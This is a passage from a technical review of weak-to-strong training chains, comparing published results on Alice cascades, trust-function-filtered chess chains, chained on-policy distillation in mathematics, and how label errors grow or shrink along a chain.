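The chain required an extra round of training and labelling but no additional prompts. It reused the first 4,000, which the intermediate model had not been trained on, whereas OpenAI's chess chain used new puzzles at every step.

### Cascaded Alice

In both 2024 chains, each student trained on its supervisor's unrevised output. In *Alice* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the student revises the supervisor's answers first. The supervisor produces 100 worked answers to each question, and a program groups similar ones. The largest group provides the supervisor's answer. A separate 70-billion-parameter model compares the groups and writes a short statement of what the supervisor seems unsure about. The student reads this statement, the supervisor's answer and its own first attempt, then writes a final answer and trains on it.

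The cascaded version does this twice. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model supervises a 3-billion model, which then supervises a 7-billion model. The tasks were questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge). The table gives the 7-billion model's accuracy in per cent. "Plain" means that students trained on the supervisor's reasoning and answers without revising them.

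| Training of the 7-billion model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, direct from 1.5 billion | 24.29 | 48.95 | 64.39 | 77.26 |
| Plain, chain | 26.31 | 57.19 | 67.53 | 83.36 |
| Alice, direct from 1.5 billion | 27.68 | 60.48 | 76.78 | 85.44 |
| Alice, both supervisors at once | 28.25 | 63.54 | 77.61 | 89.86 |
| Alice, chain | 28.83 | 64.08 | 79.16 | 90.09 |

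With Alice, the chain beat the single step on all four tasks, by 1.15 to 4.65 points. Much of that gain may come from involving a 3-billion-parameter model, rather than from the chain itself. When the 1.5- and 3-billion models supervised the student together, the average gain was 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the chain. The chain did slightly better even though its 3-billion model had learned from weak supervision, while the one in the joint arrangement had trained on correct answers.

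With plain labels, the chain beat direct transfer from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by 2 to 8 points. Wu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that chains bring no improvement with plain labels. They compared the chain with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor trained on correct answers, which beat it on every task, but a chain is meant for situations in which no such supervisor exists.

The GSM8K results also provide measured values for the two-step formula from the chess example. Each plain step recovered about 73% of its own gap, so the chain recovered 85% of the whole gap, compared with 71% for direct transfer. The second step recovered about the same share of its gap as the first, although its supervisor had trained on weak labels.

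Alice's students often scored above their supposed ceilings. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 70.99% when trained on correct solutions written by people and 79.16% with the Alice chain. The reason is probably more that the ceiling was low than that the supervision was good. The students were already capable instruction-following models, and training on their own revised answers may disturb them less than training on someone else's solutions. A comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning would settle this, but the team did not include that baseline. Some of the chain's advantage could therefore come from the other procedures damaging abilities the model already had.

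The 70-billion-parameter model that writes the statements of uncertainty is far larger than the student, so the supervision isn't purely weak. It was instructed to stay within what the supervisor knows, but pointing out where answers disagree may already hint at the error. On GSM8K, removing the statements from the chain lowered the score by 6.5 points, while removing the chain and keeping the statements lowered it by only 2.4. On TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, the chain mattered more than the statements.

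Alice requires by far the most computation of these chains. A single step needs 100 sampled answers per question, a call to the 70-billion-parameter model, and two answers from the student. The chain doubles all of this, so 1,000 questions require 200,000 supervisor answers instead of 100,000. It also requires fine-tuning a second model. The team did not try longer chains because it lacked computing power and models of enough different sizes.

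## A chess chain that trains only on labels judged reliable

In OpenAI's 2023 chess chain, each model passed on every label it produced, right or wrong. *Trust Functions*, by Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University, describes a chess chain in which a small extra network, called a trust function, estimates how likely each label is to be correct. The next model trains only on the highest-scoring labels. The final student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 38.1% for ordinary direct transfer and 40.0% for training on the same number of correct labels.

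### Scoring a label from the teacher's activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The trust function takes the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer, which can carry information about both the question and the answer. It outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is correct.

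On chess, the procedure for one teacher and one student has four steps:

1. The teacher chooses a move for each puzzle in a set with known solutions.
2. The team marks each move as correct or incorrect and trains the trust function to predict the mark from the hidden state.
3. The teacher labels a separate pool of puzzles, and the trust function scores each label without access to the solution.
4. The student trains on the 50,000 puzzles whose labels scored highest.

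The usual measure of such a predictor is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, the trust function's AUC was 0.91. Of the labels it kept, 95% matched the dataset's solution, even though the teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles.

In a side experiment on other puzzles, the AUC was 0.96 with the hidden state at the end of the answer, 0.74 with the one at the end of the question, and 0.77 with the first layer. Most of the useful information therefore appears late, after the teacher has chosen a move. Compressing the hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 16 still left an AUC of 0.87, so much of that information fits in a few numbers.

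The trust function adds almost no computation. The teacher has to process each puzzle anyway to label it, and the same pass produces the hidden state. The trust function's network for chess has four layers of width 512. Scoring one label takes about 1.6 million multiplications, ignoring constant factors, while the teacher has about 600 million parameters and uses most of them for every token.

A simpler filter, which requires no solved puzzles, keeps the moves to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this worked slightly better than the trust function (36.9% against 35.4%). For a 14-billion-parameter student, it reached 37.5%, slightly worse than no filter, while the trust function reached 44.1%. Filtering by the confidence the teacher stated in words did worse still, at 33.4%.

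### The chain from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The pretrained Qwen3 models scored 0% on these puzzles, often because they didn't produce a valid move, so the team first trained the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. The chain then went up to the 14-billion-parameter model, apparently through the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion ones. Each student trained for a single pass over its data with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

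The table shows the percentage of test puzzles on which each student's move matched the solution. "Direct" means a single training step from the named teacher.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, direct from 0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, direct from 0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, direct from 8B | – | – | 46.1 |
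| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels, same number of puzzles | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Subtracting the first row from the others separates the two changes:

| Gain over unfiltered direct transfer, in points | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain alone | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Filter alone | 8.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Chain and filter | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.1 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement at every size. Without it, chaining adds little, at least for the two larger students. With filtering, the chain's lead over direct transfer grows with student size, from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. For the 14-billion-parameter student, filtering and chaining together gain 3.1 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

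The smaller leads may be noise. When the team doubled the number of correctly labelled puzzles from 25,000 to 50,000, the 4-billion-parameter student's score fell from 38.7% to 36.3%. Extra correct data shouldn't lower the score, so a difference of about two points may just be variation between training runs. The 4.1-point lead at the end of the chain is less likely to be noise.

About half of that lead does not require a chain. Filtered labels directly from an 8-billion-parameter teacher brought the final student to 46.1%. That teacher had presumably received the same brief training on 10,000 solved puzzles as the smallest one. If so, a developer with a pretrained model of that size could skip the first three training steps and lose 2.1 points, a difference that may be noise.

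The filter already removes most wrong labels from a poor teacher, but a better teacher may still help by getting harder puzzles right, so that more of them pass the filter. The team didn't publish the difficulty of the puzzles selected later in the chain, but its mathematics experiments hint at this effect. The two hardest of five difficulty bands supplied 12% of the problems that the trust function selected for a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, 29% for a 4-billion one and 20% for an 8-billion one. Both larger teachers had a higher share than the smallest, but the share did not rise steadily with size.

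### A low ceiling

*Trust Functions* measures success as "recovery", which starts from the student's score before training. On chess that score is zero, so a student gets credit for learning to write down a legal move. PGR starts from the supervisor's score instead, but even by that measure unfiltered direct transfer to the 14-billion student recovers 94% of the gap:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{38.1 - 6.9}{40.0 - 6.9} = 0.94$$

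This result is very different from OpenAI's, where PGR on chess was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. The training differed in many ways. For example, OpenAI trained all of its students' weights for five passes over the data, rather than using LoRA for one. The Qwen3 students may also have already known a good deal of chess and needed the labels mainly to learn the answer format.

Wrong labels did the largest student surprisingly little harm. On randomly chosen puzzles, it scored 38.1% with labels from a teacher that was right 6.9% of the time, 39.1% with labels from a chain teacher that was right 34.2% of the time, and 40.0% with labels that were all correct. Removing every error from a random set of puzzles thus raised its score by only 1.9 points, while the filter raised it by 6.0, so most of the filter's benefit to this student must come from which puzzles it selects. The unfiltered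 chain is also a weak test of whether errors build up, because wrong labels could lower this student's score so little. Label quality mattered more for the 4-billion-parameter student, which gained 9.2 points from correct labels.

The OLMo 2 models, the other family in the chess experiments, left much more room for improvement. OLMo2-13B reached 54.5% with correct labels. OLMo2-1B solved 28.5% of the puzzles, and when it supervised OLMo2-13B directly, the larger model reached 38.3% without the filter and 41.5% with it. The filter raised PGR from 0.38 to 0.50, which is still far from the "near-lossless" transfer in the paper's title. A chain of OLMo models would have been more informative, but the team ran the chain only with Qwen3.

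### How weak labels can beat correct ones

The team offers three explanations for why some students did better when trained on filtered weak labels than on correct ones, and ran control experiments for two of them.

The first is difficulty. The trust function tended to select puzzles with lower Lichess ratings, and easier puzzles may be better for learning. To test this, the team drew random puzzles with ratings matched to the filtered set and kept the teacher's labels, including the errors.

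The second explanation is that some "wrong" labels are good moves. About 4.7% of the labels that passed the filter disagreed with the dataset. The team evaluated these moves with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, and often found them better than the official solution. It also reports that 66.1% of the moves led to forced checkmate.

The rules of the dataset help explain this. According to Lichess, any move other than the listed solution should leave the player considerably worse off, except when several moves give checkmate immediately. In those positions any checkmate should count, but the dataset lists only one. Such positions may be fairly common, since about 15% of the puzzles in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* are one move long and 31% involve checkmate. To test whether these alternative moves helped, the team replaced the teacher's labels on the filtered puzzles with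 the official solutions.

| Puzzles and labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, teacher's labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, teacher's labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, teacher's labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, official solutions | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
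| Random puzzles, official solutions | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

(The 4- and 14-billion scores in the last row differ by 0.1 from those given for the chain, as they do in the original.)

Matching the puzzles' difficulty without filtering out unreliable labels reproduced most of the filter's gain for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and about a third for the 4-billion-parameter student. It lowered the scores of the two larger students, so the largest student's improvement evidently did not come from easier puzzles alone.

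Restoring the official solutions lowered scores at every size, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points, which gives some support to the idea that the alternative moves are useful. The drop is odd, though, because the test also counted only the official solution as correct, so a student that learned to prefer a different checkmate would have lost marks. Differences this small may again be noise.

The more important comparison is between the last two rows, where all the labels are official solutions and only the choice of puzzles differs. Choosing puzzles with the filter raised the 14-billion student's score by 3.7 points and the 1.7-billion student's by 1.8, but lowered the other two students' scores by about a point each. The team concludes that data selection is the main source of the gains, which the 14-billion results support well but the results for the middle sizes do not.

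The experiments don't compare the filtered puzzles with random puzzles of matched difficulty that have official solutions. If the random puzzles worked as well, a developer could get the benefit by choosing easy puzzles, without a trust function. The OpenAI team had already found that models trained on easy puzzles with correct answers did well on average. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether the trust function identifies especially useful puzzles or merely easy ones with correct labels.

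The third explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the model during training. Two examples that push in opposite directions partly cancel out. The team measured how much of the examples' combined push lay along a few shared directions, and found more agreement among filtered puzzles than among puzzles chosen at random or by the teacher's confidence. They ran no experiment to show that this agreement causes better results. A set with many similar checkmates would probably produce the same pattern.

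### The labelled data behind the filter

The method needs little computing but many correct labels. The team's best chess configuration used 50,000 solved puzzles to train the trust function and another 10,000 to prepare the first teacher. That total of 60,000 is more than the 50,000 used to train the student in the comparison with correct labels. The "equal budget" in that comparison covers only the puzzles that the student trains on.

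The filtered student still did better than one trained directly on a similar number of solutions, so using the solved puzzles to train the filter was worthwhile. But correct labels are no longer scarce in this setup. The conference summary of *Trust Functions* calls the labelled data a "small set", which would be fair if far fewer puzzles were enough. In the side experiment, the AUC fell from 0.96 with 50,000 puzzles to 0.89 with 10,000, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.76 with 100. How much a student's score would drop with these weaker filters is unknown.

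A chain also needs a new trust function for each teacher. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that the hidden states of the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters contain 1,024, 2,048, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. A network built for one teacher therefore cannot take the next one's hidden state as input. Even if the sizes matched, different models would probably represent a correct answer differently.

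Every step could reuse the same solved puzzles, because each new teacher can attempt them, and the total would stay at 60,000. Using 50,000 new ones for each of four teachers would raise it to 210,000. The team chose chess because Lichess has enough puzzles to train trust functions and students over several rounds. It published quality figures only for the first teacher's trust function, so it is unclear how many of the labels were correct at later steps.

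The chain also needs many unlabelled puzzles. To get 50,000 labels of which 95% are correct, a teacher has to produce about 47,600 correct ones. If Qwen3-0.6B solved 6.9% of the pool, as it did of the test puzzles, it would have to label at least 690,000 puzzles. A teacher that solves 40% would have to label about 119,000. Lichess has about six million puzzles, which is enough for either teacher.

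This chain also uses correct answers at every step to help decide which labels to train on. In OpenAI's version, correct answers entered only through the first supervisor. The chess chain is closer to Noisy Student, which uses correct labels in every round. This safeguard works only while somebody can still check the answers.

### Beyond chess puzzles

For tasks people cannot judge, the trust function would have to learn from tasks they can judge. The single-step experiments in other subjects tested this, but the chess chain did not, because its trust function learned from puzzles in the same collection as the ones it filtered.

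A trust function trained on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 on questions about social situations to 1.00 on one set of science questions. In mathematics, a trust function trained on one set of problems and used on a much harder set had an AUC of 0.83, and 69% of the answers it kept were correct. A trust function trained on chess and used on multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

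Filtering also raised scores less in these subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, the 14-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-0.6B scored 86.0% without the filter, 87.1% with it and 87.0% with correct labels. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter student of a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 26.0%, 26.6% and 27.4% under the same three conditions. In either case, a chain could have improved only slightly on direct transfer unless it again beat training on correct labels.

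Chess itself would allow a closer test of the intended use. The team could train each trust function only on low-rated puzzles and then use it to filter labels for high-rated ones. If the filter still worked several steps up the chain, that would be some evidence that people could check the easy cases and use the trust function for the hard ones.

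## A distillation chain in mathematics that lost to direct transfer

The Qwen3 chess chain beat direct transfer when its labels were filtered. In mathematics, Yuntai Bao and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the technology company Kuaishou built eight chains for their September 2026 paper, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*. All eight did slightly worse than a student that had learned directly from the smallest teacher. The intermediate models had scored much higher than that teacher, so a model's own score is evidently a poor guide to how well it teaches.

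### Scoring the student's own answers

In most of the chains so far, the student trained on answers that its teacher had produced. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a problem, and the teacher then computes how probable it finds each token, given the tokens before it. Each token earns a reward:

$$\text{reward} = \log(\text{teacher's probability}) - \log(\text{student's probability})$$

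Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The teacher therefore scores the situations the student gets into, including its mistakes.

On average, this reward is highest when the two models' probabilities are identical, so fully maximizing it would turn the student into a copy of its weak teacher. The students in these experiments surpassed their teachers during training. Accuracy rose steadily at first, but with the weakest teacher it later fell while the reward kept rising. Bao's team therefore compared the runs by their peak accuracy, measured against the correct answers.

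The Delta variant compares the teacher with its own earlier version, from before it went through reinforcement learning:

$$\text{Delta reward} = \log(\text{teacher's probability after}) - \log(\text{teacher's probability before})$$

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gave it 0.1 before reinforcement learning and gives it 0.2 now. The ordinary reward is log(0.2/0.4), or −0.69, which discourages the token. The Delta reward is log(0.2/0.1), or +0.69, which encourages it. The Delta reward is positive because training raised the teacher's probability for the token, even though that probability is still below the student's. The Delta variant also penalises the student for drifting too far from its starting point.

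Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, explain why this change can serve as a reward. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best possible outcome satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

where *y* is an answer, *r*(*y*) is the reward it earned, and *Z* is the same for every answer to a given problem. The change in log-probability therefore ranks answers in the same order as the original reward. Bao's team trained its teachers without such a penalty, so the formula motivates the method there without guaranteeing that it works.

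Feng and colleagues also found a case in which ordinary on-policy distillation made the student worse. A 7-billion-parameter student solved 56.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 51.3%. Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, while distilling the teacher's change raised it to 63.1%.

### Eight chains compared with direct transfer

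Bao's team used the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all first fine-tuned to follow basic instructions. The problems came from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with about 14,800 for training and 6,300 for testing. A chain worked as follows:

1. The 0.5-billion model went through reinforcement learning. It wrote eight answers to each problem, and training favoured those that reached the correct result. This raised its test score by about 23 points, to 39.8%.
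2. This model taught the 1.5-billion one by on-policy distillation, on the same training problems, for up to 580 updates.
3. The best checkpoint from that run taught the next model, and so on.

The longest chains passed through every size up to 14 billion parameters, while others stopped earlier or skipped sizes. Five chains used the ordinary reward and three used the Delta reward. No model after the first went through reinforcement learning, so the later steps used correct answers only to choose the best checkpoint.

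The table gives peak accuracy in per cent. The 0.5-billion-parameter model is the teacher in every direct run. The starting scores are calculated from the team's published peaks and gains.

| Final student | Before distillation | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, chain | Delta, direct | Delta, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | about 53 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7B | about 61 | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
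| 14B | about 73 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Longer chains produced slightly lower final scores than shorter ones. In most cases, changing the reward affected scores more than changing the transfer route, since the Delta reward raised the scores of directly taught students by 2.2 to 3.9 points.

The gaps between chain and direct transfer are small enough for chance to matter. A score near 60% on 6,300 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The experiments also give a more direct measure of the noise, because the same 7-billion-parameter student had starting scores (each run's peak minus its gain) ranging from 60.1% to 61.9% across four runs, before any distillation.

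The team ran each configuration only once. It also tested the direct runs more often during training than the chains, which gave the direct runs more chances of a lucky high score. If accuracy were flat near its peak, chance alone would make the best of 40 tests up to 0.4 points higher than the best of 10, which is most of the 0.5-point gap between the 14-billion-parameter Delta students.

Chaining lost all eight comparisons, but they are not independent. The three Delta figures in the table come from successive stages of one chain, and all the ordinary 7-billion-parameter chains are compared with the same direct run. The results are good evidence that chaining brought no sizeable benefit here, and weaker evidence that it did harm. They cover only one model family and one subject.

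### A higher-scoring teacher with no better student

The 3-billion student is the clearest case of a stronger teacher failing to help. The 1.5-billion intermediate model that taught it in the chain scored 53.0%, about 13 points more than the teacher in direct transfer, which scored 39.8%. Yet the student reached 60.4% in the chain, compared with 61.4% in direct transfer.

The 3-billion model reached 73.6% when it went through reinforcement learning itself, which can serve as the strong ceiling. Direct transfer then has a PGR of

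$$\frac{61.4 - 39.8}{73.6 - 39.8} = 0.64$$

and the second step of the chain has a PGR of

$$\frac{60.4 - 53.0}{73.6 - 53.0} = 0.36$$

By the two-step formula from the chess example, the second step had to recover 0.41 of its gap for the chain to match direct transfer. If it had recovered 0.64, as direct transfer did, the student would have reached about 66%.

The drop in PGR from 0.64 to 0.36 exaggerates the difference between direct transfer and the chain, though. The student already scored about 53% before distillation, so its PGR started at 0.40 relative to the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher but at about zero relative to the intermediate model. Its score rose by about 8 points with direct transfer and about 7 through the chain.

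A 1.5-billion-parameter model can teach this student far better than the chain's intermediate model did. When the team trained the 1.5-billion model directly with reinforcement learning, it scored 63.6%, and its 3-billion student gained 17.6 points, reaching about 71%. The difference is too large to be noise, so the intermediate model must have lacked something that reinforcement learning at its own size would have provided.

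### Teacher size at equal score

The team fitted a formula to the ordinary runs that predicts a student's peak from its size, its teacher's size and its teacher's score. For teachers no larger than the student, it is

$$1 - G = 0.97 \cdot N_S^{-0.30} \cdot N_T^{0.27} \cdot (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

*G* is the student's peak accuracy as a fraction, *G*ₜ is the teacher's accuracy, and *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the student's and teacher's parameter counts in billions. The last exponent is close to 1, so halving the teacher's error rate roughly halves the student's. The exponent on teacher size is positive, so if two teachers have the same accuracy, the smaller one produces the better student. Tripling a teacher's size without improving its accuracy raises the student's error rate by about a third.

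The formula implies that a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher must score about 56% to teach as well as the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 39.8%. The chain's intermediate model fell three points short of 56%.

This isn't independent support, because the chain results helped determine the formula. Among the teachers that had completed reinforcement learning, larger models always scored higher, and size and score were so closely related that no fit could separate their effects. The chains provided the first teachers whose scores were unusually low for their size.

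The team therefore ran a separate test, in which the 7-billion-parameter student learned from a 3-billion-parameter teacher saved early in reinforcement learning, when the teacher scored 66.0%. The fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored slightly lower. The last three columns give the student's score as predicted by the full formula, by a version with both model sizes but not the teacher's score, and by a version with the teacher's score but not its size.

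| Teacher | Teacher's score | 7B student's peak | Full formula | Sizes only | Without teacher size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fully trained | 63.6 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| 3B, early checkpoint | 66.0 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| 3B, fully trained | 73.6 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 78.7 |

Only the full formula ranked the early 3-billion checkpoint below the 1.5-billion teacher. Their students differed by 3.7 points, well above the gaps between the chains and direct transfer, though this difference also comes from single runs.

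In both comparisons, the better teacher was smaller, but it had also improved more in training, and that may be why it taught better. A smaller model starts from a lower score, so it has to improve more to reach the same result. The 1.5-billion teacher had gained about 25 points from reinforcement learning, while the early 3-billion checkpoint had gained only about 13. In the chain, the 0.5-billion teacher had gained about 23 points from reinforcement learning, while the 1.5-billion intermediate model had gained 14 from distillation. The experiments don't separate the effect of a teacher's size from the effect of how much it had improved.

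The second possibility fits earlier findings. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One teacher came from the same training process as the student, and the other had gone through further reinforcement learning. The teacher with further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains and closed a larger share of the gap between student and teacher. In another test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning learned from a 7-billion-parameter model that had not. The teacher scored slightly higher, yet the student lost almost everything that reinforcement learning had added. Li and colleagues concluded that a teacher must offer abilities the student doesn't already have, and that a higher score does not guarantee this.

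This probably explains much of the chain's failure. The 1.5-billion intermediate model outscored the 0.5-billion one largely because it was more capable to begin with. The 3-billion student already had that general ability, since it matched the intermediate model's score before distillation. It lacked the skill that the 0.5-billion model had gained from reinforcement learning, which the intermediate model had learned only through distillation.

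### The feature-slot explanation

Bao's team suggests that each round of distillation passes on fewer of the original teacher's features, the internal patterns a model uses to solve problems. The idea comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). They studied a simple network that learns many tasks but can hold only a fixed number of features. They proved that the best such network keeps the features that most reduce its average error. How much a feature reduces that error depends on how common a task is and how much the feature helps with it. A small network therefore drops the features needed for rare or complicated tasks. When they pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare and complicated tasks they had added.

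A chain could lose skills in this way if each student kept only the most useful part of what its teacher offered. The slightly lower scores of the longer chains are consistent with this. But Huang and colleagues found that larger models keep more, though they studied models learning from data without a teacher. Every student in these chains was larger than its teacher, so limited capacity should matter less at each step. The loss would have to come from what the rewards convey, and Bao's team did not measure which features survived.

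### Starting from the teacher's own answers

Developers sometimes fine-tune a student on its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation so that the two models write similarly. Li and colleagues recommend this for runs that would otherwise fail. Bao's team tried it with the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and found that it did serious harm. The students made one pass through the teacher's answers to 20,000 problems, followed by the usual 580 updates of on-policy distillation.

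| Student | On-policy distillation only | After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4 | 54.8 | 6.6 |
| 7B | 72.7 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 58.3 | 19.4 |

The fine-tuning alone lowered every student to roughly the teacher's level, a drop of 32 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation then recovered only part of that drop. The 14-billion student ended up just 3.5 points ahead of the 3-billion one, compared with 16.3 points without the fine-tuning, so most of the benefit of using a larger model was lost.

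The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Imitation moves a student towards its teacher's level, which helps a student that is worse than its teacher and hurts one that is better. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a student that was worse than its teacher, which was weaker only in the sense of being smaller. The 8-billion-parameter student initially averaged 17.0% on four mathematics competitions, while the 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 48.8% after reinforcement learning. Plain fine-tuning, apparently on the teacher's answers, raised the student to 45.7%, close to the 46.5% it reached with ordinary on-policy distillation.

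The same effect may explain why chains have done better elsewhere, as in the plain version of the Alice experiments, where students imitated their supervisor's written reasoning. If imitation keeps a student's performance close to its teacher's, a higher-scoring intermediate model should help. On-policy distillation keeps it less close, so a chain has less to improve. Bao's team didn't test this by building chains from imitation alone.

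### Related methods

Neither Feng's team nor Yu's built a chain through model sizes. In the closest experiment, Feng and colleagues taught the same 1.7-billion-parameter student twice, first with the change that reinforcement learning had made to one 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, then with the change it had made to another. They report that the student could accumulate gains from both. But neither teacher had learned from the other, so nothing could be lost in passing from one to the other, as it can in a chain.

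Yu and colleagues use a method closely related to the Delta reward. They add the teacher's change to the student's original predictions and train the student towards the result. Their student scored 51.8% on the four competitions, higher than both ordinary distillation and the teacher. They leave open how far weak teachers can improve a strong student before the gains stop.

Rewarding the teacher's change does not always give an advantage. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on one mathematics competition and two kinds of puzzle, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. Averaged over several points in training, ordinary distillation scored 45.7%, Yu's method 49.2% and Feng's 37.8%. Park and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, and both methods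 are sensitive to them, so better tuning might have changed the order. Their own method reached 60.8%, but it also checks the student's answers against correct ones throughout training.

### One round of reinforcement learning for several models

Direct transfer from a small teacher is attractive mainly because it saves compute. Feng and colleagues needed about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors to put a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Transferring the small model's improvement to the large one took another 4 hours on 8 processors, which added about 32 processor-hours to the roughly 5,100 used to train the small model. A developer can reuse the same small teacher for every other model in the family.

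It is less clear how much accuracy this gives up. Feng and colleagues found that the transferred 7-billion-parameter model did better than one trained directly for the same number of steps. In the experiments by Bao's team, reinforcement learning on the student itself always gave higher accuracy than transfer. It brought the 14-billion-parameter model to about 87%, compared with 79.9% for the best student of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher.

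Like direct transfer, a chain saves compute on reinforcement learning, but its distillation takes more compute and time. To produce only a 14-billion-parameter model, the longest chain needs four distillation runs instead of one. A developer who wants all four larger models needs four runs either way, but with direct transfer they can run at the same time, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model does all the scoring. In a chain, the teachers get larger at every step and take more compute to run.

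## When errors grow along a chain and when they are corrected

The mathematics chain probably failed because its intermediate models passed on too little of the first teacher's skill. Each model in a chain can also pass on its supervisor's mistakes and add some of its own. Students correct some kinds of mistake and copy others, so whether errors grow along the chain depends on what the wrong labels have in common.

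### Labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions called SciQ. For each question, they recorded a model's activations, a long list of numbers, and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor used only the first part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, and the students trained on labels for another 13,000. The team compared three kinds of label:

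- With the supervisor's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.
- The team also took correct labels and flipped random ones until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels.
- In the third test, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

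In the third test, training removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's errors. Random errors follow no pattern, so with enough data the correct labels on similar questions outweigh them. The supervisor's errors followed a pattern that the student could learn as easily as the task.

The team saw the same contrast when it fine-tuned whole models on labels with equal error rates. Students picked up the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

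However, adding noise to a real supervisor's labels made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end. The confidence loss also does little to help when the supervisor's labels are trivial to copy. When every prompt included the supervisor's label, students trained with this loss had an average PGR of only about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.8 on the original tasks.

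### Copied and new errors at each step

Simple bookkeeping shows what these results imply for a chain. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. Let *a* be the share of wrongly labelled questions that the student also gets wrong, and *b* the share of correctly labelled questions that it gets wrong. The student's error rate is then

$$e' = a\,e + b\,(1-e)$$

The student improves on its supervisor only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, so (1 − *a*)*e* must be larger than *b*(1 − *e*).

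Suppose the first supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, and every student repeats 60% of its supervisor's errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers. The error rate falls to 21.5%, then 17%, then 14%. Each step helps less because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Now suppose that *a*, the share of errors repeated, rises from 0.6 for the first student to 0.75 for the second and 0.9 for the third. The error rate goes from 30% to 21.5%, 20% and 22%, so the third student is less accurate than the second.

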